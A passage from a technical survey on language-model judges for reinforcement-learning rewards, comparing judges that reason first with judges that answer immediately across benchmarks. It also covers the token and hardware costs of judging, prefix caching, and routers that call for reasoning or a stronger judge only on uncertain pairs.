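*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. It compared each model with extended reasoning on and off, so differences in size or general ability can't explain the results. The judge saw each pair of responses in both orders and picked the better response each time.

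They also tried to help the non-reasoning judge by showing it up to seven worked examples with correct verdicts, giving it a rubric, giving it a reference answer written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or combining several of its verdicts on the same pair. The table averages the results over RewardBench's four categories.

| Setting | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% |
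| With repeated sampling | 53.8% | 68.1% | 80.0% |
| With seven examples | 56.4% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| With a rubric | 52.9% | 71.2% | 84.0% |
| With a reference answer | 50.7% | 70.9% | 85.3% |
| Extended reasoning, no other help | 62.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% |

Extended reasoning adds about ten points at every model size, and none of the alternatives adds as much. The reference answer comes closest for the largest model, but a stronger model must write one for every prompt.

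Repeated sampling helps much less here than it did for Lail and Markham, probably because much of their gain came from breaking ties, and a judge that names a winner produces no ties.

The average hides large differences between categories. These are the points that extended reasoning added in each:

| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +19.1 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| Hard chat | +2.1 | +13.5 | +18.7 |
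| Safety | +0.3 | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Mathematics and coding | +18.8 | +21.1 | +19.0 |

On ordinary chat, the 4-billion-parameter model was already right 95% of the time, so reasoning could add little. On hard chat, the smallest model stayed below 50% with or without extended reasoning, so it seems too weak to judge these pairs. It also failed to give its verdict in the required format on 13.9% of the mathematics and coding pairs when it reasoned, compared with 7.5% without extended reasoning.

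Safety is the one category where a rubric did better than reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 84.5% with a rubric and 71.7% with reasoning, and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% and 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements apply a policy, so a clear statement of the policy helps more than open-ended thought. That's plausible, but the rubric had an advantage in this comparison. The team wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and those for dangerous and offensive requests stated that refusing was correct. To give the judge that information in training, a developer would first have to sort the prompts by whether they deserve a refusal. The published results don't include a judge with both a rubric and extended reasoning, which would be a natural combination to test.

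The researchers also counted how often each mode was right where the other was wrong, and the results match the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy. On mathematics and coding, the reasoning mode alone was right on 16.6% of pairs, and the non-reasoning mode alone on 1.7%. On hard chat the figures were 22.5% and 4.0%. On ordinary chat they were 2.7% and 1.8%, so reasoning made nearly as many verdicts wrong as it corrected.

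#### How much of the gain comes from comparing two responses

Some of this benefit may come from being less affected by the order of the two responses, so it may not carry over to a judge that scores one response at a time. In a sample of RewardBench pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders on 76.4% of the mathematics and coding pairs without extended reasoning and on 96.4% with it.

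A verdict that flips when the responses swap places is right in one order and wrong in the other. A rough calculation from these consistency rates and the accuracy figures attributes about half of the 19-point gain on mathematics and coding to fewer flipped verdicts, and the other half to fewer pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders. On hard chat, only about a fifth of the gain comes from fewer flips. A pointwise judge has no flips to remove, but reasoning might fix other errors it makes.

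A policy can learn to write longer answers if the judge rewards them, so resistance to padding matters whether or not the judge reasons first. Jayarao and colleagues tested this by having another model lengthen the worse response. The 4-billion-parameter judge's consistency was 73.9% without extended reasoning and 83.5% with it.

The pattern also held outside English. On a sample covering 23 language versions, extended reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose by 20.3 points on mathematics and coding but didn't change on ordinary chat.

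The "non-thinking" judge in the study apparently wrote some text before its score too. By the paper's estimates, the 4-billion-parameter model used only about four to seven times as much computation to generate text when it reasoned. The ratio would be far larger if the other mode had printed only a single letter. The study therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning and doesn't test a judge that writes nothing before its score, which limits its use to developers considering reasoning-free scoring.

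### The same model family on harder tests

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, again using pairs of responses, from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The non-reasoning prompt asked for "a short explanation" before the verdict, so this study also compares more writing before the verdict with less, rather than with none.

On their evaluation data, extended reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. These gains are smaller than in the earlier study, probably in part because the mix of questions differs. Half of JudgeBench's questions test knowledge, and about half of the RewardBench 2 data they used tests factuality or safety.

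The results by subject support this. On all three benchmarks, the largest gains relative to the extra text were in mathematics and coding. Accuracy on safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes fell. Zhang and colleagues find that the two modes usually agree on factual recall. Writing more can't supply a fact the judge lacks, and the tuning-fork example suggests that it may lead the judge to a wrong answer.

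The researchers also tested two 8-billion-parameter models from another family. Llama 3.1 was right 67.3% of the time, and a version of it trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, was right 79.9% of the time. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well, because the second model had extra training as well as writing out its reasoning, but it suggests that the gains aren't limited to Qwen3.

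None of these models was trained specifically as a judge. They learned to reason by solving problems, which helped them check other models' solutions but much less with other kinds of judgement.

### Creative writing, where reasoning made trained judges worse

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, studied judges of short stories. They paired stories that Reddit users had written in response to the same prompt, and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the more recent, so that it hadn't had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won as often as the shorter. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

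The team trained three kinds of judge on the same data, using open models with up to 12 billion parameters:

- a reward model that gives each story a number
- a judge that reads both stories and immediately answers A or B
- a judge that writes reasoning and then answers A or B, having learned from explanations by OpenAI's GPT-4.1

The best judges of the first two kinds were right on 78% of test pairs. Adding reasoning lowered accuracy to 72%. The test set had more than two thousand pairs, so a six-point drop is too large to attribute to the choice of pairs.

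The reasoning judges became more accurate with size, reaching 74%. The judges that answered immediately showed no significant improvement with size, so a model with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as the larger ones. These small judges were the cheapest option for this task and among the most accurate.

Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgements of narrative quality. Another explanation is that the small judges learned their reasoning from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time when asked to judge the test pairs with an explanation. A small judge trained to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning may also have learned its preferences. The judges that answered immediately could learn whatever patterns predicted votes, including ones that are hard to put into words.

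Some of those patterns may be specific to Reddit. The team's best reward model scored between 47% and 67% on five other tests of writing quality. The experiment shows that reasoning made predictions of one community's votes less accurate, and predicting those votes is a narrower task than judging literature in general.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, seems at first to contradict LitBench. It tests judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for correctness and length. It reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason and an average of 52.7% for ordinary reward models.

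The 81.8% is the score of one of three reasoning models, and it covers only the English pairs. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 62.6%. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Two of the four ordinary reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Among general-purpose judges, the paper finds no advantage for those that reason. Overall, the paper gives little reason to set aside LitBench's more controlled comparison.

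*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* presents a stronger challenge. Its judges of creative writing agreed with a reference judge more often if they had been trained to reason. Those judges had to match a stronger model's opinions, whereas LitBench's had to match Reddit votes. Reasoning may help more in predicting a model's opinions than in predicting votes. Whatever the reason, the two results rule out the claim that reasoning never helps in judging creative writing.

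### Why the studies disagree

#### The task explains most of the difference

In the Qwen3 comparison, the gain at 1.7 billion parameters varied by task, from 0.1 points on safety to 21.1 on mathematics and coding, even though the judge, the format and the way of reading the verdict stayed the same.

Less controlled studies found similar results. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025), which tests how well models evaluate summaries, non-reasoning models mostly beat their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 on average but better on consistency, which measures whether a summary's facts match the source. Judging consistency requires checking, while judging other criteria, such as fluency, relies more on impression. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds that reward models that score long texts directly perform best overall, but judges that generate text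 perform best on its reasoning questions.

More reasoning can make a judge err consistently in one direction. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, the judges generally improved as they reasoned more. But two of them generally became worse at telling whether a step's goal was achievable, because they overestimated what was possible.

#### Format and the way of reading the score explain the advice against explanations

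Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments show that the judging format alone can reverse whether an explanation helps a small judge. On RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was 81.9% accurate without an explanation and 70.2% with one when it scored responses one at a time, using the expected score. When it named the better of two responses instead, it was 64.6% accurate without an explanation and 78.3% with one. The Qwen3 studies and Wang, Zhang and Choi's advice that small judges should score without an explanation involve different formats, which may explain why they seem to conflict.

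How the developer reads the score also matters, though less. In the one-at-a-time format, Llama-3.1-8B dropped 11.7 points with an explanation when the developer used the expected score, but only 4.0 points when the developer used the most likely score.

Neither factor explains why LitBench's results differ from those of the Qwen3 studies, because all three had the reasoning judge compare two responses and used its written verdict.

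The Qwen3 results therefore don't justify adding reasoning to a pointwise judge without a test. None of these studies compares extended reasoning with an expected score from a current small model that judges one response at a time. The nearest evidence is Shen and colleagues' test on mathematics, where an immediate yes/no reward slightly beat reasoning followed by a 1–10 score. Their way of counting ties favoured the yes/no reward, so the test doesn't settle the question either.

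#### Size changes the amount of benefit more than its direction

Reasoning helps most on questions slightly too hard for the judge to answer without it. In the Qwen3 comparison, average gains from reasoning were nearly the same from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but the smallest model gained on easy chat, which the largest had already mastered, and the largest gained on hard chat, which was too difficult for the smallest.

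Strong judges may have less need to reason first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether a range of judges stayed consistent when they gave verdicts without explanations. On its harder pairs, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but the result fits Wang, Zhang and Choi's finding that GPT-4o's accuracy barely depended on an explanation when it compared responses.

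#### Fine-tuning helps if it teaches useful reasoning

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *ThinknCheck* that reasoning can help a judge even after task-specific training, whereas LitBench, which used a different task, might suggest that it doesn't. They trained one version of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to write a short rationale before deciding whether a document supports a claim, and another to give only the answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so that guessing scores 50%.

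| Judge | No reasoning | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B before fine-tuning | 55.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B after fine-tuning | 57.5% | 78.1% |

Asking for reasoning made the model worse before fine-tuning but added 20.6 points afterwards. A very small model without suitable training may write poor arguments and then base its judgment on them.

The true benefit of reasoning is probably smaller. On a second test, with scientific claims, the version without reasoning scored 21.7%, far worse than guessing, which suggests something went wrong in its training. On the main test, AlignScore, an older checker with only 355 million parameters and no written reasoning, scores 70.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scores 77.4%, so a well-trained judge without reasoning can come close to 78.1%.

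Both ThinknCheck and LitBench taught small judges to reason from an OpenAI model's explanations, so fine-tuning itself can't explain their opposite results. Part of the difference is the task, because a claim either follows from a document or doesn't. The quality of the explanations may also contribute. Before training, Rao and colleagues discarded the roughly 21% of examples in which GPT-4o-mini had reached the wrong answer. A developer who wants to teach a judge to reason should at least discard such examples too.

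#### A little reasoning can be worse than none

*OSWorld-Pro* reports that judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a low reasoning setting, perhaps because a tight limit cuts the reasoning short. In ThinknCheck, accuracy was highest for medium-length rationales. The judge accepted too many claims after the shortest rationales, often because the claim reused the document's wording, and rejected too many after the longest. Hard cases tend to produce longer rationales, so length may not cause the errors. Still, a developer who adds reasoning should compare several lengths before concluding that reasoning doesn't work.

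### When to have the judge reason first

The table covers accuracy on fixed test sets only. "One study" marks entries that rest on a single source.

| Condition | Reason first? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers to mathematics or coding problems | Yes | Jayarao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Comparing a polished wrong answer with a plainer right one, with a judge of at least 1.7 billion parameters | Yes | One study: Jayarao and colleagues |
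| Checking claims against a document, after fine-tuning on correct rationales | Yes, though the measured gain is probably too large | One study: Rao and colleagues |
| Naming the better of two responses with a small judge not trained to reason at length | Yes, at least briefly | One study: Wang, Zhang and Choi |
| Comparing ordinary chat responses with a judge that is already about 95% accurate | No | One study: Jayarao and colleagues |
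| Judging safety | Usually not; state the policy in a rubric first | Small gains from reasoning: Jayarao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues. Benefit of a rubric, one study: Jayarao and colleagues |
| Judging answers that depend on factual knowledge | Usually not | One study: Zhang and colleagues |
| Predicting readers' preferences between stories, with many labelled pairs for training | Not with reasoning copied from a general-purpose model | One study: Fein and colleagues |
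| Scoring one response at a time by expected score, with a small judge not trained to reason at length | No | One study: Wang, Zhang and Choi |
| Scoring one response at a time by expected score, with a small judge trained to reason at length | Unknown; test both on labelled examples | No direct comparison in these studies |

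## Budgeting for the judge and limiting reasoning to hard cases

A developer can estimate the judge's cost before training starts by multiplying the main quantities together. An expense that looks minor for one response, such as letting the judge write a page of reasoning, can therefore become one of the largest costs of the run.

### Counting the judge's tokens

A judge that scores one response at a time writes this many tokens over a training run:

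$$\text{tokens written} = N \times P \times G \times K \times S \times T$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $P$ the prompts per step, $G$ the responses per prompt, $K$ the number of criteria judged in separate calls, $S$ the number of samples per judgement and $T$ the tokens the judge writes per sample.

In a run of 1,000 steps with 256 prompts per step and 8 responses to each prompt, the judge has to score 2,048,000 responses. If it gives each one a single overall score without reasoning, it writes about 2 million tokens. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 982 tokens for its most thorough reasoning judge. At that length, the total would be about 2 billion.

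Judging five criteria in separate calls multiplies either figure by five, and sampling each score three times triples the result. With an open model, the number of samples $S$ can usually stay at 1, because a single pass gives the expected score, which replaces averaging over samples.

The factor $K$ can overstate the cost of judging criteria separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that sending each criterion in a separate request raised the cost by far less than it raised the number of requests. This is probably because a judge given the whole rubric at once still has to work through every criterion, which makes its reply longer.

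Pairwise judging replaces $G$ with the number of pairs, $G(G-1)/2$. A group of 8 responses needs 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, compared with 8 scores for pointwise judging. Over the same run, the judge would make 7.2 million or 14.3 million comparisons and, at 982 tokens of reasoning each, write about 7 billion or 14 billion tokens. It would also have to read two responses for each comparison.

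The extra spending may improve accuracy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that pairwise judging was the only protocol that generally became more accurate with more spending. However, that study used judges to measure models' abilities and did not train a policy on their verdicts.

### Why writing costs more than reading

The judge also has to read the instructions, the prompt and the response. It processes these tokens in parallel in one pass, but generates its own tokens one at a time, each requiring a new pass through the model. Processing an input token takes about as much arithmetic as generating an output token, but generation uses the hardware much less efficiently.

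This difference explains a surprising claim by Jayarao and colleagues, who put the extra cost of extended reasoning at less than twofold. They counted arithmetic operations. For a model with $n$ layers of width $d$, reading $L$ tokens takes

$$n\big[(4+2r)Ld^2 + 2dL^2\big]$$

operations, and writing $T$ tokens afterwards takes

$$n\Big[(4+2r)Td^2 + 2d\Big(LT + \tfrac{T(T-1)}{2}\Big)\Big],$$

where $r$ describes the width of the feed-forward part of each layer. The first term is the same per token in both formulas. The second covers attention, in which each token draws on the ones before it.

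The table gives their estimates for the 4-billion-parameter judge, in trillions of operations.

| Category | Reading | Writing, no extended reasoning | Writing, extended reasoning | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Hard chat | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Safety | 2.9 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics and coding | 3.7 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 2.5 |

The ratios average 1.8. They are low mainly because reading takes up most of the baseline's arithmetic and is the same in both modes. If the baseline had written a single token instead of a short text, the ratios would be between 1.7 and 3.2, which is still far from a thousandfold. (The paper lists identical reading costs for its 0.6-, 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, which can't be right, so only the ratios within one model are worth using.)

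The models that Lail and Markham tested cost five to six times as much per token written as per token read. They list GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. At those rates, with 1,000 tokens to read per judgement, the example run would cost about $1,500 without reasoning and about seven times as much, $10,600, with 982 tokens of reasoning per judgement.

The gap in waiting time is even wider. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 judges that can either answer with their first token or reason first. For a single comparison, the 4-billion-parameter judge took 0.05 seconds without reasoning and 21 seconds with it, and the 8-billion-parameter judge took 0.12 and 27 seconds. A busy server handles many requests at once, so reasoning would reduce a training run's throughput much less than these figures suggest.

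A developer who rents the judge should budget by price. One who hosts it should time a realistic batch, because arithmetic alone will underestimate the cost of reasoning.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and no text. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the example run would cost about $86. Perplexity's Decider costs about half that, but its service accepted at most 10 requests per second, so 2 million requests would take 57 hours. Its weights are public, so developers could host it themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each decision model with three inexpensive language-model judges on nine human-labelled datasets, and each was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. They did not use either model as a training reward.

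### Reusing the shared part of the prompt

When the judge scores the eight responses to a user's prompt, it reads the same instructions and prompt each time. Prefix caching lets the server store its intermediate results for this shared opening and reuse them. It only works up to the first token that differs, so the judging prompt should start with the instructions, followed by the user's prompt and then the response.

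If the judge scores several criteria separately, the criterion should come last in the prompt so that the cached part includes the response. Suppose the instructions and the user's prompt total 600 tokens, each response is 400 and each criterion is 50. Scoring 8 responses on 5 criteria without caching means reading 8 × 5 × 1,050 = 42,000 tokens. With caching, the server processes the 600 tokens once, each response once and each criterion once per response, which comes to 600 + 3,200 + 2,000 = 5,800 tokens.

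Caching also changes one of Jayarao and colleagues' conclusions. They found that putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's total computation about eightfold and improved accuracy by less than half as much as reasoning did. They concluded that reasoning is a much better use of computation, but their count includes processing the examples again in every call. If the examples stay the same, a server with caching processes them only once, which removes most of the eightfold increase. Adding examples would then take less computation than reasoning, though it would still improve accuracy less.

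Nothing similar exists for reasoning, because the judge generates new text for every response. Wu and colleagues do use caching to switch modes with little extra computation. Their reasoning prompt adds only one token to the quick one, so a judge that moves on to reasoning doesn't have to process the rest of the prompt again. However, they attribute most of their time savings to the comparisons that never reach the reasoning stage rather than to the cache.

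### The hardware for one run with a reasoning judge

Liu and colleagues trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with 8 responses per prompt and fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges. The policy ran on 4 machines with 8 Nvidia A100 processors each, and the reasoning judge ran on another 4 machines of the same kind. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 processor-hours, half of them for the judge.

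Preparing the judge took less compute than running it. Each pass of supervised fine-tuning took about 10 hours on 8 processors, and reasoning judges needed two or three passes. The reinforcement learning that followed took about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 processors, and the judges performed best after 100 to 200 steps. In total, preparation took roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours and is done only once, while running the judge took 3,840 processor-hours in each full policy run. Computing costs also limited the researchers' choice of judge. They used non-reasoning judges of up to 14 billion parameters but stopped at 8 billion for reasoning judges.

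Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long as pointwise judging on the same hardware, so the researchers ran no larger experiments with it. Comparing every pair of 8 responses in both orders takes seven times as many judge calls as scoring each response once. The slowdown is close to that ratio, so the judge was probably the bottleneck.

They also trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths. The table estimates the cost of the example run at each length, again using GPT-5.4 mini's prices and 1,000 input tokens per judgement. It also shows how well each version agrees with the reference judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

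| Reasoning effort | Tokens of reasoning | Tokens written in the run | Cost of the run | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 88 million | $1,900 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 410 million | $3,400 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 2.0 billion | $10,600 | 89.3 |

Going from low to medium effort adds 6.1 points of agreement for about $1,500, while going from medium to high adds another 3.4 points for about $7,200. Medium effort is better value by this measure, but Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with high-effort judges scored higher with the reference judge. That result has serious complications, which a later section covers.

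### Learning which cases need reasoning

Reasoning improves verdicts on mathematics and coding far more than on ordinary chat or safety, so using it only where it helps could save money. If every response gets a quick score and a share $q$ also gets reasoning of $T$ tokens, the judge generates an average of about $1 + qT$ tokens per response. With $T$ at 982 and $q$ at 20%, that is about 197 tokens, almost exactly what the medium-effort judge generates for every response. Tests of selective reasoning should therefore compare it with shorter reasoning on every response, as well as with full reasoning.

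Zhang and colleagues built a router, a small neural network that chooses whether the judge will run with or without reasoning. It receives an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and the two responses, and returns the probability of switching reasoning on. To train it, they ran Qwen3 judges both ways on about 40,000 labelled pairs, half of them on mathematics and coding, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took.

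The basic version maximises accuracy within a budget $C$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(z,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)] \le C$$

Here $z$ is the prompt with its two responses and $a$ is the mode that the router $\pi$ chooses. The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The cost $c$ is relative to that of a verdict without extended reasoning, for which $c = 1$.

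A router can overspend or lose accuracy if the cases it meets later differ from its training data, and the cost of reasoning varies a lot between datasets. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, it used 3.4 times as many tokens as the other mode on one dataset and 11.2 times as many on another. The robust version, called RACER, therefore plans for the worst nearby mix of cases:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\tilde\rho \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[r(z,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\tilde\rho \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[c(z,a)] \le C$$

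A reweighting $\tilde\rho$ of the training examples belongs to the set $U$ if its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original mix, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most $\delta$. The router has to be accurate on the mix where its accuracy is lowest and stay within budget on the mix where its cost is highest.

Searching every possible mix would be impractical, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst mixes have a simple form. For accuracy, each example gets a weight proportional to $\exp((\bar r - r_i)/\tau)$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. For cost, the weight is proportional to $\exp((c_i - \bar c)/\tau)$, where $c_i$ is the example's cost and $\bar c$ is the average cost. A smaller $\tau$ makes the router more cautious. With $\tau = 1$, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one, so a router that is right on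 80% of the training examples is scored as if it were right on about 60%.

Training alternates between improving the router, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost, and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the router exceeds its budget. Ignoring the reweighting, the router learns to reason when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds $\lambda$ times the extra cost. If $\lambda$ is 0.02 and reasoning adds 4 units of cost, the gain has to exceed 8 percentage points. A small bonus for randomness keeps the router from settling on one mode too early.

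On new examples of the kind it was trained on, RACER was at least as accurate as always reasoning, at about half the cost. In a separate test with the 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 85.5% with a budget of 2 and 86.7% with a budget of 3, with no further gain at 4. Reasoning on a limited share of cases gave most of the benefit.

RACER's advantage over simpler routers is less clear. With a budget of 4, it beat the best of three published alternatives by an average of 0.6 to 1.1 points across three judge benchmarks, depending on the judge's size. One alternative, which looks up the most similar training examples, was 0.9 to 3.2 points less accurate than RACER but used only about 70% as much of the budget, so the two weren't compared at equal usage.

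Zhang and colleagues did not use the router in reinforcement learning. Its robustness guarantee covers only the worst reweighting of examples the router has already seen. A policy in training can produce a new kind of response that appears in none of those examples, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

### Using the judge's own confidence

A router can also get the judge's quick verdict first and call for reasoning only if that verdict seems uncertain. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) samples several initial answers and reasons at length when their agreement falls below 0.8, though the sampling also takes compute.

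Wu and colleagues measure the judge's confidence from a single token instead. Their judge compares two responses and answers A or B, and the software calculates two measures from the probabilities for that token. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The other reflects how much probability went to words that aren't valid answers. The judge reasons only if both measures are below their averages on training pairs that it judged correctly.

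The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 77.6% across three benchmarks with quick verdicts, 84.2% with reasoning every time and 84.3% with the selective method. With the selective method, it wrote 22.5% fewer tokens and took 27.1% less time than when it reasoned every time. The savings depended heavily on question difficulty. The judge took 44% less time on RewardBench but under 10% less on JudgeBench, where it was rarely confident.

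The confidence signal was reliable when it let the judge skip reasoning. The judge stopped after its quick verdict on 5,687 of 14,632 pairs. Only 214 of those verdicts were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of them. The signal's weakness is that the judge still reasoned on the other 61% of pairs. On JudgeBench, the judge got 18% of the pairs right immediately but wrong after reasoning, so a better signal could improve accuracy as well as reduce cost.

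Both this method and RACER work on pairs of responses. A developer who scores responses one at a time would do better to decide once per prompt whether the judge should reason, for example from its average confidence across the group, because mixing quick and reasoned scores within a GRPO group carries the same risk as mixing two judges.

### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) went further and trained policies with selective judging. Their fast judge is a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B that takes two responses and estimates how much better one is than the other. Their strong judge is DeepSeek-R1.

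They separate two reasons for uncertainty. Two responses may be so close in quality that people would disagree about them, in which case a stronger judge adds little. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, in which case a stronger judge can help a lot. Their measure is meant to capture the unfamiliar pairs:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \kappa\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)}$$

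Here $h$ is the reward model's internal representation of the pair, $\phi$ converts it into a fixed set of random features and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. The matrix $\Sigma$, calculated after training, has small values in directions that the training data covered well. The value of $u$ is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and rises as pairs become less similar. Calculating $u$ takes only one pass through one model.

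The method compares pairs because uncertainty is hard to define for a reward model that scores single responses. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the preferences unchanged, so two equally good models can give the same response different scores even when neither has any uncertainty about which response is better.

When $u$ is below a threshold, the reward model's estimate stands. When it is above, DeepSeek-R1 declares a winner or a tie, and the software converts its verdict into a fixed value: a large positive number for a win, the same number with a minus sign for a loss and zero for a tie. The advantage of response $i$ is then its average margin over the other responses in the group:

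$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \tilde p_{ij}$$

Suppose a response has estimated margins of +1, +0.5 and −0.5 over three others, which gives an advantage of 0.33. If the last pair is unfamiliar and DeepSeek-R1 prefers this response with an assigned confidence of 95%, that pair's margin becomes +2.94 and the advantage rises to 1.48. One verdict from the strong judge can therefore outweigh several of the reward model's estimates.

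On fixed test sets, sending the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 was clearly more accurate than sending the same number at random. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random pairs. Judging time fell less than the number of calls, because unfamiliar pairs took longer to judge. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs took 55% as long as sending them all.

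For policy training, Xu and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts with 4 responses each, which gave roughly 117,000 pairs. The starting policy was also Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often other models rated the trained policy's answers above those of a fixed baseline on two benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
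|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 9.0%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 18.3%, most uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Policies trained with uncertainty-based routing did better than those trained with random routing in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters. The improvement over using no strong judge is less certain. It is at most 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and 1.1 on AlpacaEval, and chance differences between runs may be about as large, since one run with random routing scored 1.6 points below the run with no strong judge. On MT-Bench, routing made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, because of the cost, so it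 is unclear how much more a strong judge could have added.

The strong judge no longer has to be as large as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 78.9% on the hardest part of RM-Bench. In a poster, Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on the same part, while a well-known reward model of the same size as Qwen3-8B scored 46.6%.

### When averaging is the better use of money

Lail and Markham found that averaging several scores from a medium model was cheaper and more accurate than escalating from it to a large model. Xu and colleagues' router succeeded under different conditions, so the two results don't conflict.

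Compared with using the cheap judge for everything, the accuracy gained by routing is

$$q \times (\text{strong judge's accuracy} - \text{cheap judge's accuracy}),$$

with both accuracies measured on the escalated cases. If a developer escalates 20% of cases and the strong judge is 10 points better on them, overall accuracy rises by 2 points. Lail and Markham's two models were only 2.3 points apart once each had eight samples, and the medium model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors, so routing had little to gain. On RM-Bench, Xu and colleagues' two judges were 20 points apart.

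How to reduce a judge's errors also depends on their cause. Many of the medium model's errors came from ties and random variation, which averaging over repeated calls reduces. Xu and colleagues' reward model gives the same answer every time, so repeating its calls would not help, and only another judge could correct its consistent errors on unfamiliar pairs. With an open model, a router has to outperform the expected score, which takes only one token to compute.

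A stronger judge also helps little if it makes the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on Jev's most confident errors, the language-model judges repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. They also simulated passing both decision models' uncertain verdicts to the language-model judges. Even with the threshold chosen in hindsight, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, and using more expensive models in the second stage did no better. Routing still saved money because the decision models handled the cases where their confidence was high.

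Before building a router, a developer can check for this by running both judges on a few hundred labelled responses and counting the cases that only the stronger one gets right. If there are few such cases, or if the cheap judge is as confident on them as on the rest, the money is better spent on improving the cheap judge.

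## Choosing the size of the judge and fine-tuning it

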